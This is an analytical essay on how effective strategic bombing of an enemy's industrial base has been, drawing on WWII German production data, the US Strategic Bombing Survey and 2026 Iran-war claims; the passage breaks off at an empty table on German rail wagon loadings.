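# How effective are strategic attacks on an adversary's industrial base?

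## What is an attack on an industrial base, and how is its effect measured?

A state whose rival makes more weapons than it does can close the gap by making more itself, which takes factories, workers and usually years, or by destroying what the rival makes its weapons with. Governments still reason this way. In March 2026, days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the campaign partly by comparing production rates. He said Iran was building over 100 missiles a month against "six or seven interceptors", according to VOA's *Protecting the World from Iran's Ballistic Missile Threat* (2026). His interceptor figure looks too low. The news site Space War puts production at 96 THAAD and 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year (two types of missile that shoot down other missiles), or about 58 a month, and Rubio's figure is close only if it counts THAAD alone.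 But his argument holds even at 58 a month, because a defender fires at least two interceptors at each incoming missile and so still could not keep up.

The industrial base consists of the factories, energy, transport, materials, tools and skilled people that a state uses to make weapons and civilian goods. A strategic attack targets such sources of an enemy's strength rather than its forces in the field. Politicians tend to group the two together. Rubio's list of war aims, in The New Region's *War aim is destroying Iran’s missile-launching capacity* (2026), included Iran's missiles, launchers, navy and "the factories that make these missiles". Only the factories belong to the industrial base. Destroying a missile affects an army the same day, but destroying a factory affects it only when the missiles from that factory would have arrived.

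Capacity is how much plants could make, and output is how much they actually make. The two can change very differently after an attack.

### The industrial web

The best-known version of the idea that attacking a few well-chosen targets could collapse a whole economy comes from the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its air officers in the 1930s. *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (Gentile 2001), a history of how Americans have judged their own air campaigns, traces the argument through the school's lectures. Donald Wilson, an officer at the school, held that an industrial nation consists of interdependent parts, and that the more efficiently it organises them in peacetime, the more easily it collapses in war when an attacker disables an essential one. In 1939, Muir Fairchild told students to attack the "national economic structure" rather than the population, because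 nobody knew how heavily civilians had to be bombed to break their morale. Haywood Hansell ranked electric power as the most important target, followed by rail transport, fuel, steel and arms factories.

Historians call this the industrial web theory. In *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011), Phillip Meilinger, a retired air force pilot, compares an economy to a spider's web, which shakes all over when touched at one point. In this theory, an attacker who understands how the parts of an economy are connected can disrupt all of it by attacking only a small part.

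The theory had little evidence behind it. The theorists had studied the American economy and assumed that others worked the same way, and Fairchild admitted that the analysis was somewhat "amateurish" and needed economists. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* argues that the school looked beyond industry to a "national structure" that tied factories to both the army and the population, but that it struggled to show how damage to one part would cause failure in another. This was a serious gap because the theory depended on that causal connection.

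In August 1941 four former instructors from the school, including Hansell, turned the theory into a target list. President Roosevelt had asked what the United States would need to produce to defeat its likely enemies, and they wrote the air force's answer in nine days. Their plan, AWPD-1 (Air War Plans Division, plan 1), survives in *Victory Plan (Part B)*. It lists 154 targets: 50 power stations, 30 points on the railways, 17 on the waterways, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 works making aircraft, aluminium or magnesium. The planners expected that destroying the 50 power stations would remove about 40 percent of German generating capacity. If oil and transport were damaged at the same time, they wrote, this would "in all probability" bring about the collapse of Germany's military and civil establishment, and a land offensive "may not be necessary".

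The planners calculated the force they needed with some care, but from very few facts. On practice ranges, a single bomb had about a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square, so they calculated that 220 bombers would have a 90 percent chance of scoring one hit. British results from 15 attacks on one target suggested that aiming errors in war would be 2.25 times as large as in practice. Because errors spread bombs over an area, the planners squared that number and multiplied the force by five. They estimated that they needed about 6,860 bombers to destroy every target once in six summer months and then prevent repairs with smaller raids.

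The same document contains a British estimate that a typical power station would take about 17 hits to destroy. The planners assumed one would be enough because other bombs from the same aircraft would probably hit too, although by their own figures a bomber carried at most four. They gave no calculation for the most important step, from lost electricity to national collapse. That step was never tested either, since Allied commanders did not make the power grid a primary target, as Meilinger notes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* (2011).

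### From a hit to a changed war

AWPD-1 skipped over many of the steps between an attack and its effect on the war. A weapon has to hit its target and do physical damage, the damage has to reduce capacity, and the lost capacity has to reduce output. Lower output then has to leave fewer weapons at the front, and that shortage has to change the course of the war. An attack can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

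A hypothetical country can make 100 tanks a month but makes only 60. An attack wrecks half its tank plants. Capacity falls by 50 percent, but output falls only from 60 to 50, a loss of one sixth. If the army has 120 spare tanks in its depots, it can cover the shortfall of 10 a month for a year, and units at the front notice nothing. During that year, the attack would look like a great success in photographs of the plants but have no effect on the number of tanks at the front.

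Real campaigns have failed at each of these points. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), the official American study of the bombing's results, found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Germany fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Bombs that hit the German submarine pens failed to penetrate 12 feet of concrete. Damage did not always reduce output. German officials estimated that raids in February 1944 had wrecked most of the country's fighter plants, yet fighter production rose by 30 percent in March, according to Engineering and Science Monthly.

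Civilians can absorb the loss of industrial output. *War of attrition*, by the economic historians Harrison and Voth, finds that war production in the contest between Britain and Germany began to decline only when civilians could sacrifice no more. Until then, a government could protect its arms factories by letting civilians go short. Stocks also delay the effect. AWPD-1 warned that raids on aircraft factories would not have an immediate effect, because Germany was believed to have begun its Russian campaign with reserves of aircraft equal to its whole front-line strength. Even a shortage of weapons may not matter if something else is scarcer, since an air force with too little fuel or too few pilots would not have flown the missing aircraft.

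On 4 March 2026, four days after the war on Iran began, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen by 86 percent since the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American and Israeli officials repeatedly cited the drop as proof that the attack on launchers and stockpiles was working. That attack may have been working, but the drop could not show whether Iran's factories had been damaged. At Rubio's rate of 100 missiles a month, four days without production would have deprived Iran of only about 13 missiles. Wrecked launchers, crews in hiding or a decision to save missiles for a long war would each explain the drop better than lost production.

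On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Iran's missile production capacity "functionally defeated", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Two weeks later, Gulf states went through a weekend of some of the heaviest Iranian missile attacks of the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Hegseth could still have been right about the factories, because Iran could have fired missiles it had already built.

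### Counterfactual output

An attack's effect on output is the difference between what the country produced and what it would have produced without the attack, which is called its counterfactual output. Nobody can observe counterfactual output, so the effect is hard to measure even at the link between capacity and output, where production figures exist. Comparing output before and after the attack can mislead. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tanks in the year before an attack and 1,200 in the year of the attack. Output has risen by 20 percent, so the attack looks like a failure. But if new plants would have raised output to 1,500, the attack reduced output by 300 tanks, a fifth of what the country would otherwise have made.

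Subtracting actual output from the enemy's own production plan can overstate the loss from bombing, because the plan may have been unrealistic. If the tank ministry had promised 2,000, this method would give a loss of 800, most of it due to the ministry's optimism. Gentile records that in January 1945 the office of the Survey's chairman told its teams that planned output minus actual output would "by no means yield the loss due to bombing". It still advised them to begin from the German plans because they had nothing better.

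The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimated that the attacks denied Germany some 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when reported production was 53,000. On those numbers, Germany lost about a quarter of what it would have built. But the report compared actual production with potential capacity, and Germany might not have had the engines, metal and labour to use that capacity in full, so the true loss was probably smaller. The report's analysts also doubted whether the German air force had the fuel and pilots to use all the extra aircraft.

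Forecasts of this sort deserve the same suspicion. JNS's *Rubio says Iran at its ‘weakest point’* reports Rubio's claim that without the war Iran would have had "thousands of more missiles" in two years. That is roughly 24 months at 100 a month, and it assumes that nothing else would have slowed Iran's factories in the meantime.

### Arms output, revenue and will

An attack on an industrial base can aim to cut the enemy's output of arms or its revenue, as when a state strikes its rival's oil ports to reduce export earnings. It can also aim to break political will, so that the enemy gives in while it still has the means to fight. Attackers usually have more than one aim, and success at one is often reported as success at another.

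Each aim needs its own measure. A strike on an oil port may cost a government billions while its shell factories run as before. Whether the loss later reduces shell production depends on what the government can borrow, tax or cut elsewhere. Morale is even harder to link to production. At Casablanca in January 1943, the Allies ordered their bomber forces to weaken Germany's capacity for armed resistance by attacking both its economy and its morale. After the war, the Survey found that the bombing had lowered morale but that workers had largely kept working.

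The effectiveness of an attack on an industrial base is its effect on arms output. Revenue and morale matter only as far as they change what the factories make.

### Who measured it, and why

Most knowledge of the bombing of German industry traces back to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Secretary of War Henry Stimson established it on 3 November 1944, on Roosevelt's instruction. Its chairman was Franklin D'Olier, the president of the Prudential insurance company, who had been fifteenth on the air force's list of candidates. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the financier Paul Nitze and the lawyer George Ball, all younger than D'Olier, did the analysis. The staff eventually grew to nearly 1,600.

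Field teams followed the front into Germany, sometimes so closely that four of their members died. At each bombed plant they assessed the damage, collected production records, questioned managers and workers, and filled in a standard report. The Germans had kept excellent records but hidden many of them, and survey staff found papers in barns, caves, a hen house and, twice, in coffins. They could not reach targets in Soviet-held territory. Analysts in divisions such as aircraft, oil and transport used the findings from individual plants to assess each industry, and then the war economy as a whole. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists more than 200 studies for Europe, most of them on single plants, cities or installations.

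Where it lacked statistics, the Survey relied on interrogations, above all that of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Ball, Galbraith and Nitze questioned him over six days in May 1945, which Ball compared to finding the page of answers after months on a puzzle. Speer's testimony should be discounted somewhat because he was describing his own performance to his captors.

The larger worry is that the air force generals who had wanted the study had a stake in its findings. The air force was still part of the army, and they hoped that proof of what bombing had achieved would win them independence after the war. Gentile shows that air officers spent most of 1944 drafting the Survey's questions and designing its divisions before the civilians arrived. They asked how well bombing had worked against the German economy. The Economic Objectives Unit, a group of wartime economists, raised the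 wider question of whether the United States had been right to put so much into air power, but recommended treating that question as secondary.

The generals had reason to be careful about whom they asked to assess the bombing. In January 1944, a committee of eminent historians had told them that there was "no substantial evidence" that bombing could force Germany out of the war in the following months, and that an invasion would be necessary. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air force, sent the report to Roosevelt with a covering note that presented invasion as only one of two options. The Survey hired only one historian, to write its own chronicle.

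Gentile concludes that an impartial study was never possible. He seems right about the choice of questions, but bias seems less of a problem in the answers. D'Olier said that the air force never interfered with the work. Galbraith, who ran the Survey's economic analysis, later called the bombing of German industry, transport and cities "gravely disappointing" in an essay carried by Outlook India, a conclusion the generals were unlikely to have wanted. The plant records and production figures are useful regardless of who commissioned them. By the Survey's count, the United States had put 35 percent of its war production into its air forces, but the Survey's analysts did not ask what else those resources could have produced.

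## Why did German arms production rise under bombing until mid-1944?

Albert Speer's armaments ministry measured German arms output with a monthly index that set the average for January and February 1942, when he took office, at 100. It combined tanks, guns, ammunition, ships and aircraft, mostly weighted by their 1943 prices. *Disintegration*, a chapter of Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), gives index values of 230 for February 1944 and 330 for July. Other versions are a little lower. A commonly used monthly series gives 322 for July, and *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945* (Brauer and van Tuyll, 2008) gives an average of 308 for July to September, based on the Survey's figures. In all these versions, arms output in the summer of 1944 was about three times its early 1942 level.

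German aircraft output rose from 25,527 in 1943 to 39,807 in 1944, although the Allies dropped seven times as many bombs on aircraft plants in 1944. The table gives totals of the monthly figures in Brauer and van Tuyll, alongside the armaments index.

| Half-year | Aircraft built | Tons of bombs on aircraft plants | Armaments index in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1943 | 12,307 | 1,498 | 226 |
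| July–December 1943 | 13,220 | 4,639 | 222 |
| January–June 1944 | 17,040 | 28,136 | 297 |
| July–December 1944 | 22,767 | 16,740 | 263 |

Arms production could rise under bombing partly because most of the bombs fell late, so output grew mostly while the bombing was light. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 150,700 tons of bombs dropped on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 in the second half of 1944 alone. According to Brauer and van Tuyll, the Allies had dropped only 30 percent of their eventual tonnage when arms output began to fall. But timing can't explain the growth of the aircraft industry, which was fastest in the months when the Allies were bombing it most heavily.

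### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

In June 1943 the Allies gave the German aircraft industry first priority in their bombing plan and added ball bearings as a complementary target. Engines, tanks and gun turrets need ball bearings, and plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's. Schweinfurt looked like the kind of bottleneck the industrial web theorists had hoped to find.

On 17 August 1943, 200 B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. Bearing production there in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. On 14 October, another 228 bombers flew beyond the range of their fighter escort to attack the town and again did severe damage, but 62 were lost and 138 returned damaged. At that loss rate of 27 percent, four raids would reduce a force without replacements to little more than a quarter of its strength. The Americans suspended deep raids without escort and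 did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Survey nevertheless found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. Speer explained why in an interrogation of July 1945, printed in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022). Bearings had spent six to eight months between factory and user, and his officials cut this to 14 days. They replaced losses with machine tools already on order for new bearing plants. Designers halved the number of bearings in various kinds of equipment or switched to other types. A plenipotentiary with emergency powers repaired the plants and dispersed production. Germany also bought bearings from neutral Sweden.

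Shortening the supply line for bearings probably helped most at first. If a bearing takes six months to reach its user, six months' supply is sitting in depots and goods wagons. Cutting the delay to two weeks frees about five and a half months' supply, though only once. Schweinfurt made half the country's bearings, so when its output fell to 35 percent of the earlier level, Germany lost about a third of its bearing production. The freed stock could cover that loss for well over a year if it held the right types, and production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944.

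Speer said that arms production would have stopped completely after about four months if the Allies had hit every bearing plant at once, repeated the raids three or four times at two-week intervals, and then attacked each rebuilding effort every eight weeks for six months. He may have been right about the industry, but the Americans could not have kept this up in 1943 with the losses they were taking. The Allies ultimately dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on bearing targets, half of one percent of their total for the whole air war.

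### The aircraft plants

The first raids on aircraft plants had some success, although the raids are usually remembered as a failure. Deliveries of the Messerschmitt 109, Germany's standard fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, and deliveries of all aircraft fell by 30 percent. The Survey attributed some of this to the firms' decision to split up their plants in response to the raids, and some to bad weather, which delayed acceptance flights.

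In the last week of February 1944 the Americans returned with long-range escorts and dropped 3,636 tons on the aircraft industry. Over the following weeks they hit every aircraft plant they knew of. Allied analysts expected production to collapse. A wartime paper, *Effect of the Allied Bombing Offensive in Weakening the German Armed Forces*, records their forecast that Germany would produce 800 operational aircraft in March, including 350 single-engined fighters. Even in February, Germany had accepted 1,016 single-engined fighters, according to *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history. In March it built 2,672 aircraft of all types, more than in January. That total includes trainers and other types that the forecast left out, but they can't account for an error this large.

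The bombs wrecked buildings much more than machines. Most of the machine tools stayed usable or needed only modest repairs, and the firms moved them elsewhere. The aircraft industry also had considerably more spare capacity for airframes than for engines. The Americans mostly bombed airframe plants, where Germany could most easily absorb losses.

The German air force did not recover as the factories did. Tooze reports that it lost a third of its fighters in February and more than half in March, mostly to the escorts, and that its entire complement of fighter pilots was killed or disabled in five months. New aircraft kept arriving, but the men who received them could barely fly them. The raids contributed to these losses by drawing German fighters into combat, but that was a success in air combat that would have counted even if no bomb had hit a factory.

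It is still unclear where all the new fighters went. The Survey could not account for them, but suggested that some were lost on the way to their units, some were grounded for lack of fuel or pilots, and some perhaps existed only on paper. The official history refers to 26,000 "missing" fighters and blames officials for inventing them to calm their superiors. That seems far too many to invent, given that Germany reported building 45,800 fighters in the 18 months to December 1944. Still, the aircraft figures for 1944 may be somewhat inflated.

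### The "armaments miracle"

The Survey attributed the tripling of arms output under Speer mostly to Germany's late start and low output before him. Speer called it a miracle of armaments and took the credit. Hitler had planned for short wars, and in September 1941 he was so confident of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. In 1940 and 1941 Germany generally made fewer arms than Britain. Much of its industry worked a single shift throughout the war, and relatively few women went into the factories. When bombs destroyed a machine, there was usually an idle one to replace it.

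Later economic historians have criticized the index itself. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, point out that Speer's statisticians chose two unusually poor months as the baseline. On the same scale, ammunition output had already reached 178 in July 1940, and weapons output 126 in July 1941. The index also counted arms made in occupied countries, and repaired aircraft along with new ones. Tooze found that, for a speech in August 1944, Speer added the expected output of the first week of August to July's total. If the index included that addition too, the July peak was lower than it appears.

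Budraß and colleagues read the annual audits of seven aircraft firms, covering about half the industry, and found no sudden change in 1942. The government had moved these firms to fixed prices in 1937, five years before it did so for arms makers in general. Their earlier contracts had paid costs plus a percentage, which rewarded waste. In 1938 the government also made them concentrate on a few types of aircraft. After that, output grew because workers got faster with practice and the firms kept adding machines and people. Aircraft were about 40 percent of arms production, so the audits don't show whether the rest followed the same pattern. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for the whole arms industry, again found no break in 1942, and called the miracle a statistical construct. According to *Hitler's American dream*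 in Times Higher Education, Tooze broadly agrees that preparations made before Speer's appointment explain much of the later increase.

The dispute affects how one judges the bombing. If idle capacity drove the rise, Germany was using up a reserve that enough raids would exhaust. If new machines and practised workers drove it, capacity was growing, and the raids had to destroy plant faster than Germany added it. Both probably contributed. A machine tool bought in 1940 and run on one shift in 1943 is both earlier investment and idle capacity. The critics seem right that Speer did not cause the rise, but they have not shown that Germany lacked idle capacity when it was bombed.

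Neither account explains why the index jumped by 100 points in the five months after February 1944. Tooze credits two-thirds of that jump to the Fighter Staff, an emergency body that linked the Air Ministry with Speer's ministry at the time of the February raids. It had priority for materials, labour, food and transport. Aircraft workers worked 72 hours a week. The SS supplied concentration camp prisoners, and by that summer SS subcontractors made about 35 percent of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg works. At least 20,000 people died in the Flossenbürg camp and its satellites, which supplied the works.

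The Fighter Staff also claimed too much credit. Even the simplest fighter took six months to make, from raw material to finished aircraft, so measures taken in February could not have their full effect before August. Air Ministry officials made this point in the summer of 1944. They had a reputation to defend, having brought 560,000 workers into the aircraft industry in 1943 and started the expansion of engine production, but the six-month lag is hard to dispute. Tank output kept rising, although Speer told journalists that June that the quick recovery came from capacity moved over from the tank industry. Motor vehicle output fell from 142 on the index in January to 117 in July, so some of the extra fighters probably came at the expense of lorries.

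### Did the raids on the Ruhr stop the growth?

Output rose, but it may still have been well below what it would have been without the bombing. The Survey warned that the rising total was "not conclusive". The best evidence of a large shortfall comes from 1943.

Between March and July 1943, the RAF's Bomber Command dropped 34,000 tons of bombs on the Ruhr, the region that produced most of Germany's coal and steel, and killed about 15,000 civilians. Until then, arms output had been growing by 5.5 percent a month, according to Davies, in *Graph(s) of the week*. It then stalled, with the output index at 232 in May 1943 and 231 in February 1944. Tooze argues that the raids caused the stall. According to HistoryNet's summary of his argument, they left Germany short of 400,000 tons of steel, and the supply of critical steel parts collapsed, which held up factories far from the Ruhr. Ehlers, in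 *Bombers, ‘Butchers,’ and Britain’s Bête Noire*, adds that intercepted German messages from the summer of 1943 mention shortages of artillery spares and fighter propellers.

How much output Germany lost to the raids depends on how fast output would have grown without them. At 5.5 percent a month, the index would have risen from 216 in March 1943 to about 390 the following February, and the loss by then would have been 40 percent of potential output. That growth rate is hard to believe, because it means doubling every 13 months, and the earlier growth had started from an artificially low base. If growth had slowed to 2.5 percent a month, the index would still have reached about 283. The actual figure was 18 percent below that, so even on this cautious assumption the loss by early 1944 was substantial.

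The graph shows that output stalled, but not what caused the stall. It therefore doesn't settle the matter, as Davies thinks it does when he says "the data doesn't lie". Bomber Command left the Ruhr in July for Hamburg and then Berlin, yet output stayed flat for another seven months. Steel shortages may take that long to have their full effect, but over the same months the Americans were bombing aircraft plants and firms were moving production. The stall was probably due mostly to bombing, but not only to the Ruhr raids.

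The Survey, by contrast, had concluded that city raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production. In the ten bombed cities it studied, output usually recovered within weeks, partly because the factories stood on the outskirts. But the study covered only losses inside those cities. If a forge in Essen stopped, for example, Essen's figures would not include the output lost at a tank plant in another town that was waiting for its parts. Tooze's evidence comes from the ministry that allocated steel for the whole country, so it is the better guide on this question. He considers Bomber Command's departure from the Ruhr a serious mistake because it let German industry recover.

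In January 1945 Speer's ministry found that Germany had built 35 percent fewer tanks, 31 percent fewer aircraft and 42 percent fewer lorries in 1944 than planned. Ehlers uses the same percentages for the effect of the stall in late 1943, and says that without it Germany could have built 30,000 more tanks and 55,000 more aircraft. Ehlers seems to have mistaken the planned totals for the losses. If the 39,807 aircraft built were 31 percent below plan, the plan was about 57,700 and the shortfall about 18,000. For tanks, Tooze's figure of 18,300 built implies a plan of about 28,000 and a shortfall of about 10,000. The Survey's aircraft division also estimated a loss of 18,000 aircraft, but over 18 months rather than 12. Both estimates probably overstate the loss.

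### Guns kept at home

The bombing also diverted arms production to air defence, which did not lower the index. An anti-aircraft gun added as much to the index as a field gun of the same price, but it stood in a German city instead of at the front. Speer told his interrogators that 30 percent of all guns made in 1944 and 20 percent of the heavier ammunition were for anti-aircraft use. Air defence also used a third of the optical industry and more than half of the electrical industry's arms capacity, mostly for radar and signals equipment. The army went short of radios as a result.

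The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that battles on land destroyed only a small part of German equipment. In his view, air and sea power did more by preventing weapons from being built or from reaching the front, and by forcing Germany to put much of its production into fighting in the air. The movement of German forces supports him. By Ehlers's figures, the share of Germany's fighters facing the Soviet Union fell from 21 percent in July 1943 to 17 percent in January 1944. The number of heavy anti-aircraft guns in Germany rose from 1,700 in early 1940 to 4,500 in early 1943, and about a million men served in the air defences. In January 1945 General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American bombers, put the number of men at 750,000 to a million, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Nazi Air Force* (1945).

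Not all of these air-defence resources would have helped at the front. Many of the gun crews were too old or too young for combat. Speer doubted that the home-defence fighters would have made much difference there, though he thought the guns would have made excellent anti-tank weapons. Ehlers calculates that the aluminium in anti-aircraft fuses was enough for 40,000 more fighters, but concedes that Germany lacked the pilots and fuel to use them.

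The Allies also had to commit large resources to cause this diversion. Britain put 40 to 50 percent of its war production into its air forces. Brauer and van Tuyll think the usual defence of the bombing, that it at least tied down German resources, doesn't account for what the Allies could have done with their own, such as putting more into long-range fighters, and sooner. The Allies could sustain the exchange because in 1944 they built 3.7 combat aircraft for every German one. A state that produces less than its rival can't count on winning a contest in which each side ties up the other's resources.

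Galbraith, the Survey's economist, called the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" in an essay carried by Outlook India, and wrote that the bombing of cities had no appreciable effect on war production. He was right about the bearings but too harsh about the aircraft plants, since aircraft deliveries did fall in late 1943. If Tooze is right about the Ruhr, Galbraith was wrong about the cities.

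The airmen had two answers. In their official history, they admit that they overestimated the damage to bearing production, but they compare the number of aircraft Germany built with the number it had planned. The Air Ministry's draft plan of autumn 1943 called for 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944, and Germany built 4,219 that month, 22 percent fewer. But Speer's own experts had called the plan unachievable, so part of that gap would have existed without the bombing. Meilinger gives the second answer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, where he argues that the combined offensive did not really begin until the spring of 1944, when the Allies had enough aircraft and crews. The tonnage figures support him, but they don't justify the choice of targets. Aircraft output in the first half of 1944 rose 29 percent over the previous six months, even as 28,000 tons of bombs fell on aircraft plants. Arms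 production began its lasting decline only after the bombers had turned to Germany's fuel and railways.

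## What did attacks on fuel, railways and shipping achieve in Germany and Japan?

Germany had little crude oil. Its liquid fuel came mainly from 13 large synthetic plants that converted coal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, these plants and three small ones that opened in 1944 were the only source of aviation fuel. Oilfields in Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of all liquid fuel in 1943.

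American bombers attacked the synthetic fuel plants on 12 May 1944 and again at the end of the month. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead* records that General Spaatz made oil the primary target of both his air forces on 8 June, two days after the Normandy landings, and that the order stood until the end of the strategic air war. The RAF's Bomber Command took responsibility for attacking ten synthetic fuel plants in the Ruhr.

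Synthetic fuel output averaged 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began. It fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, a loss of 95 percent. Aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Both recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed far below their earlier levels.

The Allies did this with less than a tenth of their bombs. They dropped 213,061 tons on oil targets, according to figures from the Survey's British counterpart reproduced in 429 Squadron's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*. The monthly figures also show that tonnage alone was a poor guide to results. In September, when fuel output was lowest, the Allies dropped 13,812 tons on oil targets. In November they dropped 36,081 tons, but output rose slightly, probably because they were often bombing through cloud.

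### Leuna

Aircraft firms could move their machine tools after a raid, but nobody could move Germany's largest synthetic plant, at Leuna, to a forest or a tunnel in a few weeks. The plant ran as a single continuous process spread over 757 acres. A study by the Survey's Oil Division, posted online as *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), describes 65 gas generators that turned coke, air and steam into hydrogen and other gases. Purifiers cleaned the gases, compressors raised them to about 200 times atmospheric pressure, and thick-walled steel vessels turned them into products. Pipes connected all this equipment, and the works used up to 180,000 gallons of water a minute.

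Speer's ministry tried to disperse the industry anyway. Speer put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs in the summer of 1944, and Geilenberg had as many as 350,000 workers, most of them foreign forced labourers. They repaired the old plants and began smaller and underground ones, but the war ended before they finished the building programme.

The first attacks on Leuna, and what followed each of them, show how the campaign worked.

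| Attack (1944) | Tons dropped | Tons that exploded in the works | Output before, % of normal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 490 | 95 | 96 | Partial restart after about 10 days |
| 28 May | 133 | 41 | 8 | Restart on 3 June, 75% by early July |
| 7 July | 93 | 31 | 76 | Restart after 2 days, 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | 361 | 87 | 53 | Restart after 3 days, 35% by 27 July |
| 28–29 July | 2,945 | 291 | 35 | Further attacks kept the plant shut until 14 October |

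The bombs destroyed little of the essential machinery, most of which stood behind concrete and brick walls, but they cut pipes, cables and sewers. The raid of 12 May caused more than 250 major breaks in steam, water and power lines, and the plant could not run until crews had repaired them. The Oil Division concluded that the attacks had stopped production "largely by the destruction of man-hours rather than equipment".

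No single raid kept Leuna shut for long, so the Allies attacked it 22 times. After restarting in October, the plant reached 28 percent of capacity by 20 November, when another series of raids began. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Leuna seldom had more than a few weeks to recover, whereas Schweinfurt had been given four months.

The campaign succeeded, but it took a great deal of bombing. The Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage they aimed at the whole ball-bearing industry. Only a tenth of the bombs fell inside the works, although it was two miles long. Smoke screens hid it, 500 to 600 guns defended it by late summer, and in several early raids more bombs fell on dummy plants nearby than on the real one.

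Most of Leuna's capacity survived even though its output nearly vanished. The Oil Division thought the works could have returned to 70 percent of normal output in a few months without replacing any essential equipment. That estimate looks optimistic because the damage log in the same study gives ten months for a return to 60 or 70 percent after the last raid. But even ten months is a short time to repair a plant that bombers had attacked for a year.

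### Explosives and rubber

The attacks on fuel plants also deprived Germany of much of its explosives, which the Allies had not planned. Explosives require nitrogen compounds, which German industry made from ammonia, and many also require methanol. Ammonia and methanol are both made with hydrogen, and producing them took the same gas generators and the same sort of high-pressure equipment as synthetic fuel, so chemical firms had often built the three processes on one site. Leuna alone made about a third of Germany's synthetic nitrogen.

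National output of nitrogen fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 at the end of the year. The government first cut fertiliser's share of the supply from 54 percent to a planned 25 percent and then to nothing, which protected the munitions plants for some months. But other uses had taken roughly 35,000 tons a month, so 20,000 tons was too little even with none going to farmers. Factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only at aircraft attacking the site they were guarding, and only if they were sure of a hit.

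Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant got its hydrogen from the synthetic fuel plant at Leuna and stopped when Leuna did. By the end of 1944, rubber output was about a sixth of its wartime peak, though the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that the army had yet run short. Industrial web theorists had predicted this kind of spreading damage before the war. The bombers achieved it by hitting plants that each made several essential products and had no substitutes.

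### Pilots, aircraft and tanks

From May 1944 Germany used more fuel than it made, and within six months it had practically exhausted its stocks. The air force further cut its already shortened pilot training. New German pilots went into combat with perhaps 110 hours of flying, compared with 360 for Americans, according to Meilinger in Air & Space Forces Magazine. From August, mechanics ran in new aircraft engines for half an hour instead of two.

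German fighter production peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, when the synthetic plants made 5,000 tons of aviation fuel. That was about a ton and a half per new fighter, enough to fill the tank of a Messerschmitt 109 roughly five times if the aircraft already in service got none. In January 1945 the fuel shortage led Germany to stop building almost all aircraft except jets.

The army felt the shortage more slowly. *BDA* (Ehlers 2005), a dissertation on how the Allies assessed bomb damage, finds that until the end of July most fuel shortages in Normandy occurred because the wrecked French railways could not deliver the fuel Germany had. By August, Germany was running out of fuel. A German counterattack at Mortain was late because the tanks were waiting to refuel, and in the retreat that followed the army abandoned thousands of vehicles that had run out of fuel.

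In December 1944 the Germans began their Ardennes offensive without enough fuel to complete it, counting on capturing Allied stocks. They did not capture enough, and many armoured units lost their tanks when the fuel ran out. The Survey also reports that 1,200 German tanks stood immobile at the Baranov bridgehead on the Vistula in February and March 1945 until the Red Army overran them. This often-repeated example is less reliable than the others because the Red Army had already broken out of that bridgehead in January.

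German tank production reached its wartime peak of 1,854 vehicles in December 1944. Apart from ammunition, the oil campaign did little to reduce the number of weapons Germany built, but it left many of them unable to move. Tank output is therefore a poor measure of the campaign's effect.

### Coal and the railways

The attack on the railways reduced the number of weapons built. *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (Mierzejewski, 2007), a study centred on the German National Railway, traces the economy's collapse to industry's extraordinary dependence on timely deliveries. The most important cargo was coal, which made up about 40 percent of rail traffic and without which steelworks, power stations and steam locomotives stopped. Lorries carried less than 3 percent of the country's freight, so they could not replace the trains. Barges carried more than a fifth, but bombers closed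 the two main canals out of the Ruhr on 23 September 1944. Three weeks later a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, blocking the Rhine.

On the railways, the bombers concentrated on marshalling yards, where workers sort the wagons of incoming trains into new trains. Small consignments suffered first because they had to pass through the yards. Whole trainloads of coal needed less sorting, so coal traffic held up better for a while. The disruption to small consignments badly hurt aircraft makers, whose dispersed plants depended on trains to bring parts together. According to German testimony published by EUCMH, it often became impossible to get the right components to the assembly plants in time.

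The Survey's figures for wagons loaded across Germany show how fast traffic shrank.

| Week | Wagons loaded | Share of the August level |
|---|---|---|
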